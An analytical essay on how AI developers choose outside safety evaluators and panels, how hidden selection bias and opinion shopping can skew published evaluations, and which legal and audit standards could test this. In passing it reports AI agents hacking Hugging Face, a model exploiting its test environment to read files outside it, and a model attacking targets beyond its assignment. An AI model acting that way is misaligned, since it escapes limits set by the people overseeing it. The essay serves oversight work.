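# Verifying that AI safety evaluators and review panels were selected without hidden bias

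## Who chooses evaluators and review committees, and how the choice can be biased

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models, and the companies that build them, for signs of serious danger, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's controls. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but many also bring in outsiders, whose findings often appear in the report released with a new model. Customers, investors and regulators can read those findings as a second opinion, but their value depends partly on how the outsiders were chosen.

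Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes member companies as deciding when to engage outside assessors and how deeply. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that the companies also largely decide who runs the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 paper, work for evaluation organisations and have a stake in changing the arrangement, but the two accounts agree on the basic facts.

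### Evaluators, panels and committees

The selecting party is whoever decides on an appointment. The powers to pay the reviewer, grant access to the model or documents, and end the arrangement also matter. Different parties can hold these powers, so a reviewer who is independent of the company in one respect may depend on it entirely in another.

An evaluator is a person or organisation outside a developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, and even Illinois's new law requiring yearly safety audits has the developer retain the auditor. Some companies commission and pay for the work, while elsewhere philanthropy has covered part of the funding gap, though unpredictably, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. But only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model,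 and it can also withdraw it, so even an evaluator whose salaries are paid by a charity depends on the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them achieved only partial independence at most.

Government evaluators choose their own staff and questions. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute counted the freedom to choose which risks to test among the main benefits of outside evaluation. But it too arranged its pre-release tests with the companies whose systems it tested.

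An expert panel is a group of specialists who judge evidence that other people have mostly gathered. Governments and international bodies convene the best-known ones. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which gives technical feedback to the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. The European Commission appointed the scientific panel that supports the EU's AI Act (*2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, 2026). The convening body normally pays for such a panel and decides whether to renew its members' terms, while developers control only the evidence that the panel needs from them. Political interests are therefore the most likely to bias the membership. A developer that convenes its own panel chooses the members, pays for the panel, decides whether to renew the members' terms and controls the evidence.

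Deployment committees, which sit inside a developer or are attached to it, approve, delay or advise on the release of a model. The company's directors or executives usually appoint the members, pay them, control what they see and can replace them. A company can give up some of this control, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms and has no role in model releases. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and its trustees, who serve fixed terms, must consent before anyone ends one. Meta still decides whether to add more money.

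### What hidden selection bias is

Hidden selection bias is an undisclosed factor that makes the selecting party more likely to appoint people who will favour a particular result. The bias can also work against companies, for example if a government that wants stricter rules fills a panel with pessimists.

A little arithmetic makes the definition more exact. Call everyone qualified and available for an appointment, including those whom nobody approached, the candidate pool. Give each candidate a chance *p* of appointment and a chance *f* of returning a favourable finding. The chance that the person actually appointed returns a favourable finding is then

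average *f* + Cov(*p*, *f*) / average *p*,

where the averages run over the whole pool and Cov, the covariance, measures how far *p* and *f* rise and fall together. If the two are unrelated, the second term is zero and the appointee is, on average, no more lenient than the pool.

Suppose ten organisations could test a borderline model. Five would clear it 80% of the time and the other five 40% of the time. If the evaluator is chosen at random, the model has a 60% chance of passing. If the developer chooses, and is twice as likely to pick any given lenient organisation as any given strict one, the chance rises to 67%. Every evaluator reports honestly, and a reader of the finished evaluation could not tell that the choice was biased.

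A published selection criterion, such as a requirement for security clearance, can also bias the choice, and outsiders can debate it openly. Bias is hidden when outsiders do not know that a factor is affecting the selection.

Bias in choosing an evaluator is different from bias in the evaluator's method, though people often confuse the two. An evaluator who makes too little effort to draw out a model's abilities will understate them, and one who tunes its approach on the same tasks it later scores will overstate them; AISI warns of both. OpenAI has pointed out that a standardised harness, the software through which an evaluator runs a model, can also lead to understatement. Choosing evaluators by lottery would not fix these errors if they all used the same weak method. The two kinds of bias overlap when a company picks an evaluator because it knows that evaluator's tests are shallow.

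Declaring a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway an evaluator's judgement, does not reveal why the evaluator was chosen. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had declared several conflicts. METR said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive for "a cordial relationship" with them, and that some staff on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. Readers can take these ties into account, but they still don't know why the company chose METR over another evaluator, and the reason may have been competence. A researcher who has argued for years that a certain risk is overblown may have no ties to declare, and a company may appoint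 that researcher because of those views. Kalkar and colleagues concede that disclosure and recusal, which means standing aside from a decision because of a conflict, work for financial interests but much less well for ideological ones.

### Where the choice can tilt

Bias can enter when the qualifications are set, before anyone has a candidate in mind. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to have expertise in the risk being assessed and "security readiness", meaning they must prove they can protect confidential material before they receive any. Both requirements are reasonable, because outside evaluators vary in quality and a leak could be dangerous. But the developer decides how much security is enough, and a strict enough requirement will admit established partners and exclude a university group with equally good scientists.

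Someone then draws up a list of candidate evaluators. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also do this work, even if they do not belong to an evaluation organisation. A developer that starts from the firms it already knows will overlook them. The Forum's report names METR and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming behaviour in models, as examples of assessors with independent methods. Both are obvious choices, and a list made up only of obvious choices is narrower than the candidate pool.

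Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities. Such short notice favours organisations with staff to spare or an existing contract. The company also chooses whether to invite anyone at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that when reviews are at the developer's discretion, it may be more willing to commission one if it expects a good result. That would bias the published record even if the developer always used the same evaluator.

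A company can exclude an evaluator without rejecting it by offering terms the evaluator won't accept. In October 2026 Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that for new firms it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. There may be good reasons for caution with a new firm, but one that insists on publishing freely will walk away, and the file will show that it declined, not that the company turned it down. Short deadlines can have the same effect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, though at least 20 are often necessary according to AEF-1, an evaluators' standard of minimum conditions. SecureBio cut back its assessment and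 disclosed that it had done so. A stricter organisation might have refused, and the public would never have heard about the refusal.

Appointment is usually the first step that outsiders can see, and often they see only its outcome. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called them good picks. They may well be, but that judgement doesn't show who else was considered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for a profession of AI auditors, notes that some evaluators' identities never become public.

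Deliberate opinion shopping, which means choosing an evaluator because it is expected to give a favourable finding, would also happen at this stage. The standard precedent is the credit rating of securities before 2008. A bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies had reason to give banks the ratings they wanted because they depended on the banks' fees.

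Renewal is easy to overlook as a source of bias because nothing new seems to be decided. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The engagement was a one-off, with only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR reported several previously unknown vulnerabilities, so there is no sign that the prospect of a return visit softened its findings. Over many engagements, though, renewal can tilt a roster that began balanced, even if no single decision looks odd. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of lenient and strict evaluators, and after each round keeps 90% of the lenient and 60% of the strict. After three rounds, lenient evaluators make up 77% of those who remain.

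### Bias that nobody intends

Most of this bias can arise unintentionally. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. People with the right skills tend to have learned them at or near the companies, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths in their careers. The evaluator METR works out of a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. A manager at a developer who asks colleagues for recommendations will hear the names of people those colleagues have met.

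Shared ideas, like personal ties, can bias selection. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by the Center for Democracy & Technology, describe evaluators and company staff who share both professional circles and ideas about which AI risks are real. They fear a "monoculture". A selecting party inside such a circle can apply its criteria in good faith and still keep appointing people who share its views on what is worth testing, because it sees those views as a sign of competence. Outsiders could be unable to distinguish the result from deliberate bias.

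A company also cannot solve the problem by barring everyone with a connection to it. Many experts on the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. It proposes barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and requiring everyone else to disclose their holdings. Charnock and colleagues likewise call a blanket exclusion impractical and undesirable. This seems right for now, but it means that almost any selection, honest or not, will include some reviewers with ties to the company, so such ties alone are weak evidence of bias.

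Evaluators can be influenced by the wish to be invited back. The best-documented case is a report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR after six days on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. By their own account, then, the pressure was real but had little effect on the substance, and outsiders have no independent way to measure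 that effect.

Some evaluators feel that pressure more than others. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a Redwood author wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a pity for the organisation but would not threaten its existence. Such a loss could threaten an evaluator whose whole programme depends on early access to models. If companies prefer dependent evaluators, perhaps only because they are easier to work with, the selection favours those with the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.

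### The order of a check

Selection can be biased without anyone intending it, so an outsider learns little by asking whether the selecting party meant well. It is more useful to start with a claim that could in principle be shown false, such as "the company did not favour candidates it expected to clear the model", rather than a vague one like "the panel was fair". The outsider can then decide in advance how convincing the evidence must be and list the missing facts, above all who was in the candidate pool and what the company already knew about each candidate's likely verdict. From that list, the outsider can work out which documents to demand. The most important are the selection records, which show who was considered, approached, rejected and appointed, by whom, when and why.

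Once the outsider has the records, they can check the reviewers' declarations of interest against other sources. They can then look for patterns in the appointments and verdicts that neither chance nor a legitimate criterion would explain. This statistical analysis has to wait for the records because a pattern can't be interpreted without knowing the pool it came from. Finally, the outsider can judge whether the procedure allowed the selecting party to bias the choice, and whether doing so would have left a trace.

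## What must be shown, and how strong the proof must be

An outsider can sometimes prove that a selection was biased, such as with an email in which a manager turns down an evaluator for being too strict. No comparable evidence can prove that a selection was unbiased, because that would require ruling out every undisclosed factor that could have biased it, including those nobody has thought of. The decisive evidence is also private, because it concerns why someone preferred one candidate to another, which even that person often doesn't know.

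Courts have long had the same difficulty with bias in judges. In the House of Lords' *Magill v. Porter* (2001), a case about a local-government auditor, Lord Hope wrote that actual bias was "likely to be very difficult" to prove. The auditor had insisted he was unbiased, and Lord Hope agreed with a lower-court judge who gave those assurances no weight. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), the majority noted that a judge who honestly examines their own motives may still misread them. A developer's statement that it chose its evaluators on merit is therefore weak evidence, even if sincere.

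Professional auditors refuse to examine vague claims. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of "the system is fair", which no auditor can check. An auditor can, however, check whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. "The panel was chosen without bias" is equally vague and must also be replaced with a claim specific enough to check.

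### A ladder of claims

Four narrower claims can replace it. Each is harder to establish than the one before and closer to what readers of an evaluation want to know, but none implies the others.

The easiest thing to show is that the selecting party followed a stated procedure. The outsider needs the written procedure, proof that it existed before anyone discussed candidates, and the selection record to compare with it. Exceptions deserve the most attention. If the rules required three candidates and the company approached only one, someone should have recorded the reason at the time. But a company can follow a bad procedure. If the rules require a manager to pick "the most suitable" organisation, almost any choice complies.

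The next claim is that the reviewers have no ties to the company in listed categories, such as shares, recent employment, consulting fees or family relationships. Checking it requires a published list with minimum amounts and look-back periods, signed declarations, and records to compare the declarations with, such as the company's payments. "No conflicts of interest" is too vague to check, so the claim needs to be specific enough to disprove, such as "nobody on the team has received more than $5,000 from the company since January 2024". The claim doesn't cover anything missing from the list, which rarely includes shared opinions.

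It is harder to show that the make-up of the appointed group fits a neutral choice from the candidate pool. The outsider needs to know the pool and have a measure of each candidate's leaning that predates the appointments, such as past verdicts on similar models. Suppose again that five of ten candidate organisations are lenient and five strict, and that the developer appoints three. A neutral draw produces an all-lenient group about 8% of the time. A developer that is always twice as likely to pick any given lenient organisation as any given strict one produces an all-lenient group 22% of the time. Such a group is therefore suspicious but far from conclusive evidence of bias. A group with at least one strict member offers little reassurance, because the biased developer would still appoint such a group 78% of the time. The test cannot be used on a single appointment, because a group of one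 has no mix of members to examine.

The last claim is that the findings match those of an evaluator the developer did not choose. Someone else, perhaps a regulator or a large customer, has to appoint a second evaluator to test the same version of the model with the same access and time. Everyone should agree beforehand on what counts as a match. If the findings match, the developer's reasons for choosing the first evaluator matter much less. But two evaluators who learned their methods from the same people may overlook the same danger. A mismatch can also occur without bias. For example, two evaluators who each clear a borderline model 80% of the time would disagree about it in roughly a third of cases if they reached their verdicts independently.

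### How other fields test for bias

A critic of an AI evaluation can borrow tests of bias from courts, arbitrators and financial regulators. Most of these tests concern ties, and they differ in how much suspicion they require.

The best-known English test for bias comes from *Porter v Magill*. John Magill, an auditor, had investigated councillors in Westminster and announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, which the councillors argued showed bias. The House of Lords asked whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" would see a real possibility of bias. Lord Hope thought the press conference was self-promotion, but he found no real possibility of bias because Magill had stressed that the findings were provisional. A "real possibility" is a low threshold, but the observer is "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious", according to a later ruling summarised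 in the New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008). The test also covers unconscious bias. In *Lawal v Northern Spirit*, published by BAILII, the Lords used it to end a practice in which barristers argued cases before lay tribunal members they had previously sat with as part-time judges.

*Caperton* is closer to selection bias, because one side had helped to choose the judge. Don Blankenship, the head of a coal company that had lost a $50 million verdict, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the West Virginia court that would hear the appeal, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused to stand aside and joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the probability of actual bias was unconstitutionally high. It was enough that someone with a stake in the case had "a significant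 and disproportionate influence in placing the judge on the case" when the appeal was foreseeable. Nobody had to show that Benjamin was biased or that the money had won the election. The majority called the facts extreme and expected the rule to apply rarely. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought the rule too vague for judges to apply.

Failure to disclose a tie can be enough to overturn a decision. In *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside an arbitration award in a dispute over a painting job. One side had paid the neutral third arbitrator, an engineering consultant, about $12,000 over four or five years, partly for work on the projects in dispute. The other side learned of this only after losing, and did not allege actual bias. The Court held that arbitrators must disclose dealings that might create an impression of possible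 bias. Justice White, concurring, would have required disclosure only of more than trivial business, and saw no reason to exclude the best-informed candidates automatically.

American courts still disagree about how far that ruling goes. A commentary published by the Maine Legislature attributes its strictest wording to only four justices. Davidson (2012), an arbitrator, reported that courts everywhere except the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required more than an appearance of bias before setting an award aside. A petition listed by SCOTUSblog asked the justices to decide whether an award can be set aside when an arbitrator "might reasonably be thought biased", or only when a reasonable person "would have to conclude" that the arbitrator was biased.

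The International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024) set a lower threshold for disclosure than for disqualification. Arbitrators must disclose anything that may raise doubts in the eyes of the parties. They must step down only if the doubts are justifiable, meaning that a reasonable third person who knew the facts would see a likelihood that something other than the merits may influence the decision. Arbitrators must disclose two or more appointments by the same party within three years. A footnote makes some allowance for fields such as maritime arbitration, where parties often reappoint people from a small specialised pool, as AI developers do. Failure to disclose does not by itself disqualify an arbitrator, but it can raise justifiable doubts in English law, according to Mondaq's *IBA publishes updated guidelines on conflicts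 of interest in arbitration*.

The guidelines also cover opinions, which most conflict rules ignore. An arbitrator need not disclose a general article on a legal question that comes up in the case, but should disclose any public position they have taken on the case itself. Under the same rule, an AI evaluator would not need to disclose an essay arguing that people exaggerate cyber risk, but should disclose a post calling the model under test safe.

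The SEC (2021), the US securities regulator, asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that a public company's auditor was incapable of objective and impartial judgement. Its Rule 2-01 also lists ties that automatically end an auditor's independence, whatever their actual effect. For example, nobody on the audit team may directly own any of the client's shares. METR also applies a reasonable-person test to declarations of interest.

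These tests can give different answers about the same person. Suppose a publicly listed developer hires a small firm to test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer has hired the firm twice before in the past three years. The firm's lead tester earned $12,000 from the developer for occasional advice, most recently a year ago, and told nobody. She also owns $500 of its shares, which she declared. Her report clears the model.

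| Test | Does it exclude her? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real possibility of bias (House of Lords) | Probably not | The sums are small and the advice is over, though her silence counts against her |
| Intolerable probability of bias (U.S. Supreme Court, *Caperton*) | No | The facts are ordinary, not extreme |
| Duty to disclose (U.S. Supreme Court, *Commonwealth Coatings*) | Yes | She concealed fees as large as the consultant's |
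| Justifiable doubts (International Bar Association) | Probably not | She should have declared the fees and earlier appointments, but silence alone is not enough |
| Reasonable investor (SEC) | Yes | She owns shares in the company she is testing |

The two exclusions have different remedies. If she had declared the fees at the start, she would probably not have been excluded under *Commonwealth Coatings*. Under the SEC's test, declaring the shares would not have helped, and she would have had to sell them before taking the job. A critic who says an evaluator "lacked independence" should therefore name the test being applied.

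None of the answers depends much on the developer having picked the firm. The *Caperton* majority confined its ruling to extreme facts, and an evaluator doesn't decide a dispute between two sides. The majority's warning about the danger when "a man chooses the judge in his own cause" would exclude every evaluator a developer hires only if it were taken literally. British law dealt with the problem more directly in Magill's case. The Audit Commission, a public body, appointed council auditors so that councils could not choose their own, and Lord Hope counted this among the safeguards of Magill's independence.

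### Who has to prove it

American jury law has a method for disputes about selection, set out in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). The prosecutor at the trial of James Batson, a Black man, had used peremptory challenges, which let a lawyer reject jurors without giving a reason, to remove all four Black people from the pool of possible jurors. Earlier law had in practice required a defendant to show a pattern across many trials, which hardly anyone could do. The Supreme Court replaced that requirement with three steps. First, the defendant points to facts from their own trial that suggest discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a neutral reason for rejecting the jurors. Finally, the judge decides whether that reason is genuine or a pretext, and the defendant still has to persuade the judge that there was discrimination.

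The same steps would work for evaluators. If a developer drops an evaluator soon after a critical report and hires one that has cleared every model it has tested, that should be enough for a first showing. The developer might answer that it needed stronger security. The outsider can then check whether that requirement predates the critical report, whether the new evaluator meets it, and whether the developer waived it for anyone else. Courts make similar comparisons. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the justices compared jurors whom prosecutors had rejected with those they had kept, and found that the stated reasons for rejection applied to both.

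*Batson* also has a well-known weakness, because the Supreme Court later held in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995) that the neutral reason need not be persuasive or even plausible to pass the second step. The challenger must then show that the reason is a pretext, which requires records. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the defence succeeded almost thirty years after the trial, largely because an open-records request had turned up the prosecution's notes, in which someone had highlighted the names of the Black jurors. A defence lawyer can see the whole jury pool and every rejection, whereas an outside critic of an AI developer usually sees only the evaluator that got the job. It would be unfair to expect as strong a first showing from the critic.

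An undisclosed tie could also be enough to establish bias unless the other side rebuts it. Justice Fortas took a similar position in his dissent in *Commonwealth Coatings*. He accepted that an arbitrator's silence about past business supports an initial claim of bias, but thought the other side had rebutted it in that case because everyone agreed that the arbitrator had been fair.

There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer from the start, because it holds the records and can keep them with little effort. It can also avoid having to justify its choice by letting someone else choose. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. Without a rule like this, a company whose records would embarrass it is better off not keeping any.

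The argument against making developers prove the absence of hidden bias is that nobody can, so they would always lose. Some records contain security details or the names of rejected evaluators who would rather keep the rejection private. In a field of a few dozen organisations, innocent ties are so common that a hostile critic could make an initial case for bias against almost any appointment. Much outside evaluation is voluntary, so a heavy burden of proof could deter developers from using outside evaluators at all, a risk that already concerned METR and Redwood.

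The best compromise is to divide the burden of proof between the critic and the developer. Once the critic has presented modest initial evidence of bias, the developer should have to produce its selection record and a specific reason for its choice, to a confidential reviewer if necessary. The critic should still have to persuade others that the reason is false. If the developer refuses without good reason to produce anything, outsiders can fairly conclude that the record would not have helped it.

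### What an assurance report would certify

Outsiders may rely on a professional who has examined the evidence instead of judging it themselves. ISAE 3000, the international standard for such work outside financial accounts, distinguishes two levels of assurance, as Brown explains. With limited assurance, the practitioner reports whether anything came to their attention suggesting that the claim is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more evidence, and the practitioner gives a positive opinion that the claim is right.

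In a limited-assurance report on selection, the practitioner might state that nothing suggested the company had departed from its written procedure. In a reasonable-assurance report, the practitioner would give the opinion that the company had followed the procedure in all material respects. Neither report would certify that the procedure was fair or that nobody had a hidden preference. Similarly, the practitioner could certify only the listed categories of ties. The make-up of a panel is harder to certify because there are no established criteria for measuring how lenient an evaluator is.

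Experience in Europe suggests that auditors can verify the procedural claims. The EU's Digital Services Act requires reasonable-assurance audits of very large online platforms. According to Brown, whose company BABL AI had lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000, auditors could answer questions such as whether a platform had followed its own policies, but struggled to judge how its algorithms behaved because there were few criteria for doing so.

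ISAE 3000 distinguishes the party that commissions the assurance work from the party being examined, although one organisation may be both. A developer that hires someone to certify its choice of evaluator has made another choice that needs checking, so a customer, regulator or insurer should commission the certificate instead.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in findings about an AI company's safety and security. They don't rate how the auditor was selected, so a firm the company hand-picked may have carried out an "AAL-2 audit". But if the selection process itself were audited at one of these levels, what the audit could establish would depend on the access that level provides.

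An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks and uses limited internal documents. The auditor largely accepts the company's statements and could do little more than repeat its account of the selection. An AAL-2 audit takes months and includes staff interviews and records of decisions. It can reveal gaps between policy and practice, so it could support the claim that the company followed its procedure, at least for the appointments the auditor sampled. It would probably miss a long-running effort to conceal something. An AAL-3 audit lasts for years and gives the auditor continuous access to relevant internal messages, where the real reasons for an appointment are most likely to appear. It also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor.

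Only AAL-4 makes comparing findings part of the audit, using several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies. It is meant to withstand deliberate deception. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026, and that AAL-4 would be achievable in late 2027 at the earliest. It gave rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2. Examining selection alone should cost far less, since it requires records and interviews but no model testing.

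### Which standard suits which use

How strong the proof must be depends on what someone intends to do with it. The all-lenient group of three from the earlier example is about 2.7 times as likely to come from the biased developer as from a neutral one. Someone who began with a 50% chance of bias should therefore raise it to 73%, and someone who began with 20% should raise it to 40%. Either probability is high enough to justify asking questions but too low to justify an accusation of fraud.

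A documented fact that would trouble a fair-minded and informed observer is enough to justify press criticism, provided the journalist has asked the company to explain it. The criticism should claim no more than the evidence supports. A journalist can fairly write that "the company would not say who else it considered" even if the choice was excellent, but needs evidence of motive to write that "the company picked a friendly evaluator."

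A buyer is not accusing anyone and can go elsewhere, so it can put the whole burden of proof on the developer. It should ask for reasonable assurance that the developer followed a written selection procedure, and for a short list of banned ties like the SEC's, because fixed rules are easy to write into a contract. The list should not hold everyone on the team to rules as strict as the SEC's, or few evaluators would qualify. If a model failure could kill people, the buyer should also appoint a second evaluator and compare the findings.

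Disqualifying an evaluator harms a particular organisation and shrinks an already small pool. The English test of a real possibility of bias seems right for this decision, combined with the International Bar Association's practice of requiring disclosure first and judging the doubts afterwards. If an evaluator failed to disclose dealings that were more than trivial, that should count as initial evidence of bias, which the evaluator can then rebut. If the problem emerges only after the report is published, a fresh evaluation is usually better than a long argument about the old one. The courts took a similar view of Magill's investigation, where any unfairness mattered less because a court could rehear the whole case.

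Legal liability needs the strongest proof. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and many American states require clear and convincing evidence of fraud. An appearance of bias will not meet either standard, and a lopsided set of appointments rarely will without supporting documents or testimony. Claimants have a better chance if they can point to a specific false statement. If a company told customers that it had chosen its evaluator by open competition, but its records show that it approached only one firm, the claimant does not have to prove why the company preferred that firm.

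## What the company knows that outsiders do not

A finished evaluation usually names the organisation that ran the tests and summarises the findings. The company holds nearly all the other information an outsider would need to check how that organisation was chosen, while each evaluator knows only its own part.

### The private facts

Outsiders can partly reconstruct the candidate pool. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so a journalist could write to all of them and ask whether the developer had approached them about a particular model. The replies would not reveal which organisations the company considered and dropped without contacting. Some organisations may also have signed a non-disclosure agreement before talks began.

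Only the company has a full list of who declined and the reasons they gave. That list may still not include the real reasons, because an evaluator that hopes for future work has a motive to stay vague.

A company that wants a lenient evaluator can learn the most from earlier private results. A developer that has worked with an evaluator several times has seen its drafts, its unpublished findings and how readily it gave way to objections. A company can gather similar information about individual experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes specialists who try out a model and score it in surveys. Over several releases, OpenAI could learn from such scores which specialists are strict, even if it never set out to do so.

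Contract terms determine what an evaluator may say. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators, which require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt defines confidential information to include the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI also says that it offers to pay all its assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. An outsider can't confirm this for a given evaluator without seeing the contract, and even if it is true, the hope of being hired again may still influence the evaluator.

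The company also knows what changed between an evaluator's first draft and the published text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, opens with a log of six dated changes, including a corrected set of health scores and the removal of a comparison chart. The log is good practice, but it starts on the day of publication, so it leaves out earlier changes. OpenAI disclosed more for its gpt-oss models, recording which of the outside reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

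Finally, outsiders may not know whether the evaluator tested what the company released. AISI, the UK government's evaluator, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders try to break a model's safeguards, had confirmed that the final safeguards worked. A respected evaluator had examined the model, but the evidence for the final safeguards came from testers OpenAI had organised.

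### Which developers name their evaluators

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both named their main outside evaluators but left some contributors anonymous. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra credits AISI, Apollo Research and Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test their defences. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported work by AISI, SecureBio, Sequitur Research and Irregular for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and identifies two other contributors only as leading experts.

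AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm, which said that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm had tried. In the summary of its card for the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that "a partner" had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but because the summary doesn't name the partner, its readers would not know whom to ask for a second opinion.

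Google has a history of giving incomplete lists of its outside testers. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* reports that Google mostly did not specify which outside groups tested two early Gemini models. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named AISI and three firms, followed by "and more". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on independent external safety testing and another on work with other third parties. That distinction is useful because a contractor who helps a developer build its own tests is not an independent evaluator.

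When a company names its evaluators, outsiders can question them and check their ties, but they can't tell from the list whether anyone else tested the model and went unmentioned. This is true even if the company publishes unflattering findings, and OpenAI plainly doesn't suppress everything it dislikes. The Astra card reports that, in AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. Apollo had three days for its tests and said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

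### How much opinion shopping can hide

A simple calculation shows how much that missing information matters. Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator clears 30% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, a single neutral evaluator would clear 60 of the 200 flawed ones and 760 of the 800 sound ones. A model it has cleared therefore has a 60 in 820 chance of being flawed, or about 7%, compared with 20% before the evaluation.

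Now suppose the company can find the most lenient of five evaluators for this particular model, perhaps by having all five test it privately and publishing one result. A flawed model then fails only if all five flag it. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time, so the company can get a flawed model cleared about 83% of the time. A sound model is almost always cleared. The chance that a cleared model is flawed is now about 17%, barely below the chance before testing.

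A company could instead try evaluators one after another and stop when one clears the model. The third column of the table gives the chance that the model is flawed when readers know only how many evaluators the company was prepared to try. The last column gives that chance when readers learn that every evaluator before the final one had flagged the model.

| Evaluators | Chance that at least one clears a flawed model | Chance of a flaw, if readers see only the clearance | Chance of a flaw, if only the last evaluator cleared it |
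|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 51% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 94% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | Over 99.9% |

If one evaluator has flagged a model and a second has cleared it, the model is more likely flawed than not, because sound models rarely fail the first test. Yet the published clearance would look the same as one obtained on the first attempt. One truthful sentence on how many evaluators tested the model and what each concluded would be more useful to readers than many pages about the evaluator that cleared it.

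The table assumes that every evaluator saw the same version of the model. If the company fixed the flaw after the first report, a later clearance is evidence that the fix worked, so readers need the dates and version numbers too. The table also assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. If all five used the same method and always agreed, the company would gain nothing by shopping among them. If they shared a single verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance of a flaw after a clearance would be about 13%.

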